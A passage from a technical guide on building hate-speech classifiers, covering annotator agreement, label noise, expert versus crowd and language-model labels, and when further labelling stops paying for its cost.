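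*Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023) tried to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity by drawing a sample from many datasets and matching its size to the best single dataset. The sample also had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, so any advantage could also come from balance. All the language models did best when trained on everything, which suggests that quantity still mattered. By contrast, *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) varied the number of Wikipedia comments while keeping the class ratio fixed, and its results contradicted the assumption that more data makes a better classifier. The results may differ because the larger sets in the 2023 study added new sources, while those in the 2020 study only added more comments from the same source.

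*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) found that training on two outside datasets mostly worked better than training on one, except when neither dataset transferred well by itself.

The new posts can be synthetic. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained DeBERTaV3 on synthetic posts, with no hate speech written by people. The model's average F1 on four benchmarks was 77.5%, 1.1 points below that of Claude Opus 4.6, a large general-purpose model. Synthetic posts could fill gaps for groups that rarely appear in a team's data, but good benchmark scores don't show that the classifier will have few false alarms on real traffic.

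Before paying for labels, a team can get some idea of whether a source will help by comparing its vocabulary with that of the training data. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.7 between the overlap in two groups' vocabularies and how well a classifier trained on one did on the other. The current classifier is therefore most likely to misclassify posts whose vocabulary is very different from the training data. These posts are worth labelling only if they are also common on the platform.

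The most direct test is to label about 500 posts from the new source and 500 more from the old one, with the same instructions and a similar share of positives. The team would then train one classifier with each batch and compare them on a random sample of real traffic. If only the new posts help, more posts from the old source would add little. If both help, the original test set was probably failing to show the improvement. If neither does, the classifier may be close to its limit, or the random sample may contain too few positives to show a difference. The limit could also come from the labels, if annotators disagree about what counts as hate.

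## Label errors and disagreement between annotators

Two annotators can give the same post different labels because one of them clicked the wrong button, or because they disagree about what counts as hateful. Careless errors are mostly random, so a classifier can average them out if it has enough examples. Disagreements are more systematic. An annotator who considers insults about nationality merely rude will label nearly all of them harmless, and a classifier trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

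Having annotators discuss the comments they labelled differently helps to distinguish label errors from real disagreement. Umansky, Kubli and colleagues (*Improving hate speech detection with large language models*, 2026) had three experts label 494 comments from Swiss newspapers. The experts initially agreed on nearly 80% of the comments and discussed the rest until they reached a consensus. Of 69 disputed comments that at least one expert had called hate speech, 47 ended up as hate speech, 8 as toxic but not aimed at a group, and 14 as harmless. Annotators usually correct a slip once it is pointed out, so comments that need a long discussion probably point to a gap in the policy.

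Annotators can't settle every disagreement through discussion. The survey by Kath and colleagues gives the example of "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which can be neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone. It also describes a study in which annotators who tended to think badly of themselves labelled significantly more messages as harmful than others. Adding annotators would make the majority label for such messages more stable, but those in the minority wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

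### Cohen's kappa

Suppose that two annotators, A and B, read the same 1,000 posts and each marks 50 as hateful.

| | B: hateful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hateful | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A: harmless | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 posts, or 96%. But if each had picked 50 posts at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%, because 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

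κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.055/0.095, or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa depends on how common positives are. If each annotator had marked 400 posts and they had still agreed on 96%, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa would be 0.92. This makes it hard to compare kappas from samples with different shares of positives.

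A low kappa can result from problems with the instructions. In *Improving Classification through Weak Supervision in Context-specific Conversational Agent Development*, Datta, Phillips and colleagues (2020) asked trained educators to sort teachers' questions by type. Kappa rose from 0.49 in the first round to 0.79 in the second, after the team had worked on its guidelines and added a category.

### Errors in the training labels

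The standard analysis assumes that every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, whatever the post contains. If a phrase is hateful in a share η of its uses, annotators will then label it hateful in a share (1 − 2ρ)·η + ρ, as *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) sets out. The cost in labels follows in three steps:

1. Suppose that the phrase is hateful in 70% of its uses and ρ is 10%. Annotators label it hateful 66% of the time.
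2. The classifier has to work out whether the share is above or below half. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 16, which is a factor of 1 − 2ρ, or 0.8.
3. The typical error of an estimated share is about 0.5/√n, so detecting a gap 0.8 times as large takes 1/0.8², or 1.56, times as many labels.

In general, n noisy labels are worth roughly n(1 − 2ρ)² correct ones.

| Share of labels flipped | Value of 1,000 labels |
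|---|---|
| 5% | 810 |
| 10% | 640 |
| 20% | 360 |
| 30% | 160 |
| 40% | 40 |

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) shows that randomly flipping a fraction ρ of labels doesn't change the rate at which error falls with the number of labels n, but multiplies the upper bound on error by about 1/(1 − 2ρ). Since that bound is proportional to 1/√n, making up for the flips takes about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) proves a bound with this factor for decision trees, which take majority votes among similar examples.

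These are upper bounds, so a good method might need fewer labels. *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations* (2026) gives a lower bound for any method, which grows at a similar rate when noise is heavy. Raising the share of flipped labels from 20% to 40% increases the minimum number of labels about tenfold, compared with ninefold under the simple rule.

Under the power law fitted earlier, a 10% flip rate would lower the macro F1 from 0.730 to 0.705 for the team with 1,000 labels. With 4,000 labels the loss would be only 1.3 points, because the plateau doesn't change. These estimates assume that errors are equally likely in both classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that a network can still reach the best possible classifier under such noise if it has enough data and the flip rate ρ is below one half. When annotators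 make more mistakes on one class than on the other, the network usually can't reach that classifier, so the plateau is lower.

Experiments show that noise slows learning, though not always by the predicted amount. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) found that image classifiers could tolerate a lot of random noise if they had enough correct labels, but that they always did better when trained on those correct labels alone. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022), making 5% of the training labels wrong flattened the whole learning curve. The rule predicts a loss equal to a fifth of the labels at every dataset size, but here the loss grew with the dataset. The rule was derived for two classes and the plant data had nine, but the result is still a reason to treat the table's estimates as optimistic.

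### Errors in the test labels

Errors in the test set limit the score that a team can measure, however good the classifier is. If annotators flip test labels at rate ρ, independently of the classifier's mistakes, then

measured accuracy = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × true accuracy

With 10% flips, a perfect classifier scores 90%, and a real gain of one point appears as 0.8.

Label errors limit the measured score much more when the class is rare. Suppose a test set of 10,000 posts has 50 positives, and annotators missed 10 of them and wrongly marked 10 harmless posts as positive. Only 20 labels are wrong. A perfect classifier flags the 50 real positives, but only 40 match the labels, so its measured precision and recall are both 80%. Its F1 on positives is 0.80 and its macro F1 is 0.90. A team that sees its macro F1 flatten near 0.90 may conclude that the classifier has stopped improving, when label errors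 are limiting the score.

Errors in test labels can make a classifier look worse than it is. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that under uniform noise, the best classifier's accuracy on correct test labels barely changes until the noise reaches a tipping point, while its accuracy on noisy test labels falls from the start.

### False positives among rare positives

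The rule also fails when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 0.16%, 100,000 random posts contain 160 positives and 99,840 negatives. If annotators find every positive but wrongly mark 1% of the negatives as positive, they add 998 false positives, so 86% of the 1,158 posts labelled positive are harmless. At 30% prevalence, the same error rate would make about 2% of the positive labels wrong.

Labelling harmful posts as harmless matters far less than the reverse error. If annotators missed 1% of the positives, the dataset would lose one or two positive examples and gain one or two mislabelled posts among nearly 100,000 negatives. To keep fewer than 10% of the labelled positives wrong, annotators could mislabel no more than about one negative in 5,600.

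The (1 − 2ρ)² rule, under which a 1% error rate is equivalent to losing 4% of the sample, applies to overall accuracy. That is a poor measure for rare content, because a program that never flags anything is already 99.84% accurate. A rough calculation for the labelled positives suggests a much larger loss. If only 13.8% of them are real, the difference between a word's frequency in labelled positives and in negatives shrinks to 13.8% of its true size. The 1,158 labelled positives are then worth about 1,158 × 0.138², or 22, correctly labelled ones, instead of 160.

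This assumes that the false positives are otherwise ordinary posts. If they are mostly insults that don't target a protected group, the classifier will also learn to flag insults.

### Google's advertisement study

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, August 2025), from Google's advertising business, reported that a few hundred expert labels could match or beat about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. Krause and Chang fine-tuned two language models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, on two tasks of finding ads that break a policy. One task was harder than the other, judging by how well experts agreed.

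Their method is a form of active learning:

1. A prompted language model labels a large set of ads as violating or benign.
2. The system groups similar ads within each class and looks for places where the two classes overlap.
3. It picks pairs of very similar ads that have different labels, favouring pairs that cover more of the data, and sends them to experts.
4. The team uses some of the expert labels for fine-tuning and the rest for testing, then repeats the process with the new model.

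The team stopped after five or six rounds, when the models had stopped improving. The table gives kappa between the models and the experts, and kappa for the people involved.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-labelled training ads | about 400–450 | about 250 |
| Experts with one another | .81 | .78 |
| Crowd workers with experts | .59 | .41 |
| 1.8B model, crowd labels | .24 | .13 |
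| 1.8B model, expert labels | .25 | .13 |
| 3.25B model, crowd labels | .36 | .23 |
| 3.25B model, expert labels | .56 | .38 |

With expert labels, the larger model's kappa rose from .36 to .56 on the easier task and from .23 to .38 on the harder one. The smaller model did about as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 crowd labels. No model came close to the experts' agreement with one another, and .38 is below the .4 that Krause and Chang describe as generally acceptable.

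The study can't show how much of the gain came from label quality, because experts replaced crowd workers at the same time as the system selected confusing ads and the share of positives rose from about 5% to about 40%. The test ads came from the same selection process as the expert-labelled training ads, so they resembled those ads more than the crowd-labelled ones. Comparing crowd and expert labels on the same few hundred ads would have isolated the effect of label quality.

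The crowd labels may also have been unusually poor. Krause and Chang say that fewer than 1% of ads in real traffic are clickbait, their example of a violation, yet about 5% of the crowd labels were positive. If the crowd labelled a random sample of traffic in which violations were about as rare as clickbait, most of its positive labels would have been wrong. Krause and Chang don't explain how the team chose the ads for the crowd to label.

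The test sets had only about 250 and 150 ads. With 150 ads, a kappa of .38 has a margin of error of roughly ±.15, as large as the gain on the harder task.

The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no detailed results. In the experiments they report, the reduction was between 220-fold and 400-fold. They say that labels need a kappa above .8 to beat crowd labels reliably, although the larger model improved on the harder task with labels that had a kappa of .78.

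### Coders of differing quality

Umansky and colleagues changed only who labelled the comments, which makes the comparison cleaner. Five groups labelled the Swiss comments, and at least three people from each group read every comment. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, on each group's majority labels for 100 or 250 comments, then compared the model's labels with the experts' consensus.

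The F1 scores below are for harmful comments of any kind and are calculated from error counts that Umansky and colleagues published in a supplement. Krippendorff's alpha is an agreement measure similar to kappa that works for more than two annotators.

| Coders | Alpha within group | F1, 100 labels | F1, 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Activists | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
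| Prolific crowd workers | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Citizen scientists | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Appen crowd workers | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Adding labels from trained research assistants improved the classifier, but adding labels from Appen workers or activists made it worse. Agreement within a group doesn't guarantee that its labels match the policy. The activists agreed with one another fairly well, but they set a higher bar than the experts for calling a comment harmful. The model trained on 250 of their labels wrongly flagged only 18 of 256 harmless comments but missed 105 of 238 harmful ones.

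Umansky and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning helps only if the labels are better than the model's own. The untuned model had an F1 of 0.79, and only fine-tuning on the research assistants' 250 labels improved on that. But the 0.79 came from a different prompt. With the prompt used for fine-tuning, the untuned model scored 0.54, and fine-tuning on any group's labels gave a higher score.

The error counts also add up to 494, the total number of comments, so the test included the comments used for training. This favours accurate labels, because a model that memorises them gets those comments right. The ranking of the groups is plausible, but the five-point gain from the research assistants' extra labels is probably overstated.

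### More annotators or more items

With a fixed budget, labelling each item three times instead of once means labelling a third as many items. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) tested this trade-off with 12,000 annotations of possibly offensive statements. Its scores are averages over three kinds of model.

| Use of the annotations | Score |
|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 81.5 |
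| 4,000 items, three labels each | 80.4 |
| 10,000 items, two more labels for the 1,000 most suspect | 81.6 |

Single labels also beat triple labels on the three other language tasks in the study. On offensive language, relabelling the items where the model's prediction most strongly contradicted the label did no better than single labels, given a typical variation of 0.5 points between runs. Relabelling random items did worse. Even replacing all 12,000 single labels with the best available labels raised the average only to 82.0.

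The (1 − 2ρ)² rule gives the same answer. If annotators independently err 20% of the time, a majority of three errs 10.4% of the time. By the rule, 12,000 single labels are worth 4,320 correct ones, while the same number of annotations combined into 4,000 majority labels is worth about 2,510.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proved that one label per item is the best use of a large budget if annotators are right at least 82.5% of the time. The method estimates each annotator's reliability by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, so each annotator has to label many items. The proof assumes that the two classes are equally common, but hate speech is much rarer than other content on a platform.

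Datta and colleagues seem to find the opposite for toxic comments. In their experiment, 16 annotators labelling 1,300 examples gave better results than 8 annotators labelling ten times as many. But they added annotators in order of how much each had labelled, and the overlap between annotators also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repeated labelling. They also tested on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments.

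Teams that want majority labels can save money by skipping annotators who are likely to be outvoted on an item. *Minority Reports* (2025) describes a method for predicting who they are, which cut costs by 35% and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority labels. For hate speech, however, the skipped annotators may be the ones who recognise an insult that others miss.

### Labels written by language models

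Language models can now label as well as many human annotators. Untuned GPT-4o-mini, with its better prompt, matched or beat every group in the Swiss study except the research assistants. It found 226 of the 238 harmful comments but also flagged 106 of the 256 harmless ones. In random traffic, where harmful comments are rare, that error rate would make most flagged comments false positives, though newer models may flag fewer harmless comments.

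Labelling the data again with the same model adds little. When Umansky and colleagues ran the untuned model three times, its hate speech labels agreed almost perfectly (alpha = 0.95), so most of its mistakes recurred across runs and a majority vote can't remove them.

Different models may make different mistakes, so a majority vote can correct some of them. In the media-bias work that Kath and colleagues describe, classifiers trained on the majority labels of three models came close to or beat classifiers trained on expert-labelled datasets. Voting helps less if the models share a bias. The survey cites research that links under-labelling of abuse to training data with mostly negative labels, and over-labelling to safety training. Many models have gone through similar training, so they may share these biases.

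### When to label an item again

For rare content, a second label is most useful on a post that someone has already marked as positive. The table compares three ways to allocate 100,000 readings in the earlier example with 0.16% prevalence. It assumes that annotators find every positive, wrongly mark 1% of negatives as positive, and make their mistakes independently. The last column uses the same rough calculation as before.

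| Use of the readings | Real positives | False positives | Worth in correct positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 posts, read once | 160 | 998 | 22 |
| 33,333 posts, read three times | 53 | 10 | 45 |
| 98,855 posts, read once, with a second reading of those marked positive | 158 | 10 | 149 |

The second readings take only about 1% of the budget and remove nearly all the false positives. Using them on new random posts instead would add about two positives. If annotators also overlook some real hate, a third person should settle disagreements, so that one mistaken "harmless" label doesn't discard a positive.

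A new labelled item usually helps more when positives are common, label errors are random and performance is still improving as data is added, as in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

The team should recheck test labels more often than training labels, because it uses the test labels for every comparison. Rechecking all the labelled positives and a random sample of the negatives, without showing annotators the classifier's scores, is fairer than rechecking only the posts where the classifier and the label disagree. Rechecking only those posts would inflate the score, because it would correct the errors that count against the classifier and leave those that count in its favour.

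If careful annotators still disagree about a post after a second reading, more labels on it will mostly measure how opinion is divided. The team then has to decide what its policy covers, write the decision into the guidelines and relabel similar posts.

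## Deciding when further labelling is not worth its cost

A team should estimate how many points of macro F1 the next batch of labels will add and what each point is worth to it, then label the batch if the total value exceeds the cost. The team with 1,000 labels would pay $600 for another 1,000. That is $86 a point if its macro F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.80, but $1,200 a point if it rises only to 0.735. The power law used earlier predicts a gain of 2.9 points, or $207 a point.

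### A worked example

Let V be the value in dollars of one point of macro F1, and let c be the cost of one label (not the plateau constant in the power law). Under a log-linear fit with slope β1, one more label at N labels adds 100·β1/N points. That label only just pays for itself when 100·β1·V/N = c, so the best place to stop is

N* = 100·β1·V/c

Doubling the value of a point doubles N*, and doubling the cost of a label halves it. The intercept β0 does not affect N*, because it does not change how much further labels improve the classifier.

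For the monolingual Spanish model, β1 is 0.0792. If V is $100 and c is $0.50, both values invented for illustration, N* is about 1,580 labels.

Suppose a team has 1,000 Spanish labels and can buy more only in batches of 1,000, at $500 a batch. When Röttger and colleagues doubled the training set from 1,000 to 2,000, the average score rose only from 0.83 to 0.84, a gain worth $100. Before rounding, the gain could have been almost two points, but even that would be worth less than $200. Based on the measured scores, stopping at 1,000 is therefore the better choice, although the fitted line predicts a gain of 5.5 points, worth $549.

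| Labels | Cost | Value of predicted gain | Value of measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | $50 | $549 | $600 |
| 200 to 400 | $100 | $549 | $700 |
| 500 to 1,000 | $250 | $549 | $300 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | $500 | $549 | $100 |

The team can't see the last row before paying for the batch, but it can see the row above, where the latest doubling gained three points, not 5.5. Unless the curve steepens again, the next doubling will gain at most about three points, worth $300, so the team already has good reason to stop.

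The answer also depends on the test set. On the Spanish HateCheck cases, the same doubling raised the model's score from 0.60 to 0.64. If a point on that test is also worth $100, the batch is worth $400. To break even, a point would have to be worth $125.

### What a point is worth

An extra percentage point of recall is worth more on platforms that carry more content, while the cost of a label stays about the same. Nigerian Twitter had roughly 1,500 hateful tweets a day, so one more point would catch about 15 more of them daily, or 5,500 a year. If the platform valued each catch at $1, again an invented figure, that point would be worth about $5,500 a year. On a forum with three hateful posts a day, it would be worth about $11 a year.

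A large platform can therefore be right to keep labelling when the curve is nearly flat. If a point of macro F1 were worth $5,500, the one point gained from the last doubling of the Spanish labels would be worth 11 times its cost. The power laws fitted to the Spanish averages predict a further gain of 1.3 to 1.8 points if the number of labels rises from 2,000 to 4,000. The extra labels would cost $1,000, so even at the lower forecast they would pay for themselves if a point were worth more than about $770.

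The formula for N* breaks down at such values. When V is above about $500, N* is more than 8,000 labels, where the Spanish line predicts an impossible macro F1 above 1. A power law gives a more believable answer:

N* = (100·a·b·V/c)^(1/(1+b))

Here a and b are the power law's constants. If b is 0.5, making a point ten times as valuable raises N* by a factor of 4.6, compared with ten under the log-linear fit. Cutting the cost of labels tenfold has the same effect. If machine labelling cut the cost by 95%, N* would rise 20-fold under the log-linear fit but about sevenfold under the power law.

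The cost c should cover annotators' pay, supervision and support. It should also include a price for their exposure to abuse, uncomfortable as that is to set, because leaving it out treats the exposure as having no cost. Each batch can have fixed costs too, such as training annotators and revising the guidelines, which make it cheaper to buy fewer, larger batches. Mohr and van Rijn note that a well-known method by Weiss and Tian ignores fixed costs, in which case a team might as well decide whether to continue after every label.

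They also describe an objection by Sarkar and colleagues to reporting only the best stopping point. Every batch might be worth buying by this calculation, yet the final classifier might still be too poor to use. A team should therefore estimate the plateau before committing to a long labelling project.

### Stopping when the curve looks flat

The simplest rule is to stop when the score first falls. Mohr and van Rijn report that John and Langley, who considered this rule, thought it often stopped too early because measured scores vary by chance.

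An experiment with medical text shows how costly this can be. In *On the diminishing return of labeling clinical reports*, Lamare, Olatunji and Yao (2020) trained classifiers to find ten kinds of abnormality in chest X-ray reports. One was BioBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on medical text. The table shows its area under the precision-recall curve on one of the two test sets.

| Training reports | Score |
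|---|---|
| 300 | 0.878 |
| 600 | 0.920 |
| 1,500 | 0.918 |
| 3,000 | 0.933 |
| 6,000 | 0.928 |
| 15,000 | 0.944 |
| 30,000 | 0.949 |

A team that stopped at the first fall would have stopped at 1,500 reports and missed about three points.

Lamare and colleagues conclude that a classifier fine-tuned on 6,000 labelled reports performed comparably to one fine-tuned on 30,000. The difference was 2.1 points, so at 50 cents a label, the extra 24,000 labels would cost about $5,700 per point. A small forum would not pay that much, but a large platform might.

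The overall score also hides differences between the ten kinds of abnormality. When trained on less than 5% of the data, the classifiers did poorly on fractures, lung lesions and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Some of these were rare, and radiologists described others in vague or hedged terms. Pneumothorax appeared in 3.5% of the training reports, compared with 33% for support devices such as tubes. A moderation team that looked only at its overall curve could likewise stop labelling while the curve for threats was still rising. A curve for online abuse will probably also flatten later than the one for radiology reports, because radiologists write in a limited vocabulary.

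Progressive sampling is a more careful way to check the slope. In the version by Provost and colleagues that Mohr and van Rijn describe, the program trains the classifier on increasingly large subsets, each a fixed multiple of the last. At each stage it also trains on slightly different sizes nearby, estimates the slope from the resulting scores, and stops when the slope is close to zero. Critics' objection that the additional training runs can take too long matters little for compact classifiers with a few thousand labels. Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned 120 monolingual models in about four hours without graphics processors.

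John, Kors and colleagues (2020) point out in *How little data do we need for patient-level prediction?* that none of the studies proposing slope rules specify how close to zero the slope of the learning curve should be. They instead chose the smallest training set whose AUC was within a fixed distance of the AUC with all the data. They applied this rule to 227 learning curves for predicting illnesses from American insurance records, where the median rate of positives was between 0.6% and 1.9%.

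| Accepted loss of AUC | Median share of data saved |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% |
| 0.005 | 37.3% |
| 0.01 | 58.5% |
| 0.02 | 78.5% |

The saving depends so heavily on the accepted loss that no universal threshold makes sense. A team should choose its threshold based on the value of a point of performance and the cost of a label. The method also needs the full dataset, so it can only show afterwards how many labels were unnecessary. John and colleagues used logistic regression, so their percentages won't carry over to fine-tuned language models. Their way of measuring dataset size probably will. They counted only positive examples because that number was more closely related to the speed of learning than the total was.

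### Forecasting from a pilot

A team can label a pilot set, train classifiers on parts of it, and extrapolate the learning curve before it flattens. Mohr and van Rijn describe a method by Last that calculates the best dataset size from a power-law forecast and the costs of labels and errors. This avoids the several rounds of buying labels that a team needs if it waits for the benefit to fall.

Forecasts of this kind can be accurate. *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding* tested them on classifying film reviews, news stories and encyclopaedia entries. The researchers trained a small language model on 1% to 10% of each dataset and used the results to predict its accuracy when trained on 55% to 100%. Predictions from a combination of three formulas were off by about 0.9 points on average. Stopping once the improvement fell below a threshold worked less well.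 This rule stopped at 19% to 51% of the data, where the estimated accuracy differed from the accuracy with all the data by 2.4 to 5.6 points.

A simple refinement is to give the larger training sets more weight in the fit, because their scores are less noisy and their sizes are closer to those of interest. In one test on film reviews, this reduced the power law's average error from 0.78 points to 0.44.

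These results are encouraging for large projects, but 10% of the data was still about 1,700 to 39,000 labels, and many moderation teams never collect that many. The classes were also fairly balanced, and the researchers measured accuracy, which is nearly useless for rare content.

The chest X-ray study by Nechaev and colleagues is closer to the problem of rare positives. Its pilots contained between 5 and 50 positive images, with five negatives per positive, and the researchers repeated every training run ten times. The error in predicting the final score fell quickly until the pilot had about 50 to 100 positives, and fell only slightly after that.

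Their estimates of how many labels a model would need to reach a target score were much less reliable. For an AUC of 0.90, the estimates ranged from 8 positives to more than a million, depending on the condition and the pre-trained model. They forecast that 67 positives would be enough for one model to reach this score on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but it scored only 0.81 with all the available training data. The forecast was badly wrong unless the dataset contained fewer than 67 examples of this common finding.

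Fifty positives seems a reasonable minimum for a moderation pilot, though hate speech takes so many forms that it may need more. At a prevalence of 0.16%, finding 50 by random sampling would take about 31,000 labels and cost about $19,000 at 60 cents each. OpenAI's active learning yielded 3.09% hateful content, and at that rate finding 50 would take about 1,600 labels and cost about $1,000. However, the resulting learning curve could then be used to forecast only the gain from labelling more posts selected in the same way.

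A single forecast also doesn't show how uncertain it is. In *Sample size determination via learning-type curves*, Dayimu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2023) compared an ordinary power-law fit with a Gaussian process, which allows the true curve to deviate from the power law and gives a range of likely scores at each size. They warn that extrapolating from small samples can be very unstable. They propose taking the shape of the curve from a larger, related dataset and only its height from the new one. In their example, they used records of 1,978 breast cancer patients, plus as few as 50 patients from another group, to predict how well a model would do in that second group.

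A moderation team could reuse the shape of the learning curve from a classifier it has already built for another language or policy, but only if the two projects use the same starting model and have similar shares of positives. The Spanish curve would have been a poor guide to Hindi, where the monolingual model learned nothing measurable from its first 50 labels.

Uncertainty bands usually assume that the chosen formula is right. Mohr and van Rijn explain that if the measured scores had no noise, the band would have no width, yet the forecast could still be wrong. It is safer to base the decision on several formulas. In the earlier comparison, which used Spanish scores from 50 to 500 labels, the predicted gain from 1,000 to 2,000 labels was seven points with a logarithm, three with a power law and none with an exponential. At $100 a point, those gains are worth $700, $300 and nothing, and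 the batch costs $500. When the formulas lead to different decisions, it is better to buy a smaller batch and refit the curve than to trust any one of them.

### Stopping active learning

Forecasts for random labels don't apply directly to active learning, so its stopping rules often look at the model's behaviour on unlabelled posts instead.

One stopping rule is based on comparing successive classifiers. The team sets aside a fixed group of unlabelled posts, scores it after every round of labelling, and stops when the decisions hardly change. This needs no extra labels, but the team should measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, because two classifiers that flag few posts will agree on nearly all of them anyway.

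Another rule is to stop when few posts in the pool have scores near 0.5. Scores far from 0.5 indicate confidence, but because of path dependence the classifier may be confidently wrong about kinds of abuse missing from its training data. Both rules could therefore end the labelling while the classifier still misses most of the abuse.

These rules can show that examples chosen by the current selection method no longer change the model. Before ending labelling, the team should try another way of finding positives and test the classifier on a random sample.

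### Gains too small to measure

All of these methods depend on test scores, which are very imprecise when positives are rare. The random sample of Nigerian tweets contained 49 hateful ones. With a recall of 60%, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 49) = 0.07

or 7 points, so the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. A one-point gain can't appear at all, because finding one more tweet raises recall by two points.

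Reducing the standard error to one point would require 2,400 positives in the test set. At 0.16% prevalence, that means labelling 1.5 million random tweets, which would cost $900,000.

Comparing the old and new classifiers on the same tweets helps because the tweets that both find or both miss cancel out. Suppose the new classifier finds three hateful tweets that the old one missed, but misses two that the old one found. Recall rises by two points, with a standard error of about 4.6 points. If the classifiers still disagreed on a tenth of the positives in a larger test set, it would need about 4,000 positives for a one-point gain to be twice its standard error.

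This calculation doesn't include the variation between training runs, which can add several more points of uncertainty.

A gain can be worth buying even when nobody can measure it, because the decision depends on the expected gain. A large platform might reasonably pay $500 for a batch that its fitted curve predicts will add a point worth $5,500, but spending hundreds of thousands of dollars to check that prediction would make no sense. More test labels are worth their cost when the result could change an expensive decision, such as whether to sign a large labelling contract or replace the classifier.

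### Getting more from test labels

A team can make its test labels more informative by carefully choosing which examples to label. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) studies how to do this for classifiers that sort email at Yahoo. In an illustrative example, a random test sample of 5,000 emails contained 246 positives. Precision was 86.3%, with a margin of error of 5.3 points, and recall was 56.1%, with a margin of 6.2 points. Both margins exceeded the company's limit of 5 points.

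The method takes separate random samples from the emails that the classifier flags and those that it doesn't. Labelling a larger share of flagged emails always makes the precision estimate more certain. The recall estimate is most certain with a balance of the two, because the team also needs enough unflagged emails to find the positives that the classifier missed. In the example, 265 flagged and 4,340 unflagged emails were enough to meet both targets. A purely random sample would need about 7,700 by the ordinary formula.

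Most of the saving for recall comes from using the exact share of all the company's email that the classifier flags, as the formulas of Shang and colleagues do, instead of estimating that share from the sample. The company can count it without any labels.

Rarer classes remain expensive to label. At 0.16% prevalence, a classifier with 60% recall misses about one positive in every 1,600 unflagged posts, so a team would have to label about 160,000 unflagged posts to find 100 missed positives.

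Pinterest's way of measuring prevalence suggests a better approach. Dobi and colleagues set each item's chance of selection in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing model. When they calculate prevalence, they weight each item by one divided by its chance of selection, so an item with a one-in-ten chance counts as 10 items and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as 1,000. The weights correct for the oversampling of risky content, so the estimate doesn't depend on which content the existing model can detect.

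Across three policies, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with sampling by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, depending on the policy, Pinterest can usually detect when weekly prevalence changes by 5% to 6.5% of its average level.

A moderation team could use the same kind of sample to estimate its classifier's recall and precision. It can't use posts chosen by uncertainty sampling, because most of the pool had no chance of selection. The main weakness of Pinterest's method is that a violation with a very low risk score receives so much weight that it can shift the estimate substantially by itself, which widens the margin of error.

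More labels also don't help if the labels are unreliable. Dobi and colleagues say that for many policies, inconsistent decisions and changes in the mix of topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling does. When inconsistent decisions are the problem, they improve the instructions and have people check selected items. A moderation team should do the same before it pays for a larger test set.

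### When policies and language change

A decision to stop labelling is provisional because all these forecasts assume that future posts will resemble past ones and that the same rules will apply to them. Mohr and van Rijn say that without this kind of stability, it is impossible to extrapolate a learning curve over time.

A policy change can make existing labels wrong. If a platform narrows its definition of hate speech, some old positives become negatives. Rechecking 1,000 old positives costs $600 at 60 cents per label, whereas finding 1,000 new positives by random sampling at 0.16% prevalence would cost $375,000. A broader definition is harder to handle because the team has to search the old negatives for newly banned posts.

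Labelling now is also worth less if an expected change will make the labels outdated. Suppose a point is worth $100 over a year, but the platform plans to rewrite its policy in six months. If the rewrite makes the old labels useless, V is only $50, and N* in the Spanish example falls from about 1,580 to 790.

Language changes more gradually, as people invent new slurs and coded phrases. Shang and colleagues recommend testing classifiers on fresh data at regular intervals, for example every two weeks or every month. With 4,605 labels per test at 60 cents each, monthly testing would cost about $33,000 a year. For a small classifier, this is far more than the training labels cost, so a team should budget for it from the start.

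The labelling process can change too. When a provider updates the language model that a platform uses for labelling, measured prevalence may shift even if the content stays the same. Dobi and colleagues keep the same model version where possible, record which policy and prompt versions produced each label, and sometimes relabel old content so that figures from different periods remain comparable.

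A team that stops at 1,000 labels should decide in advance what would make it resume labelling, such as a new policy or a fall in recall larger than the test's margin of error. The first few hundred new labels may then bring large gains again, as they did when Williams and colleagues moved classifiers to a new group of public figures.
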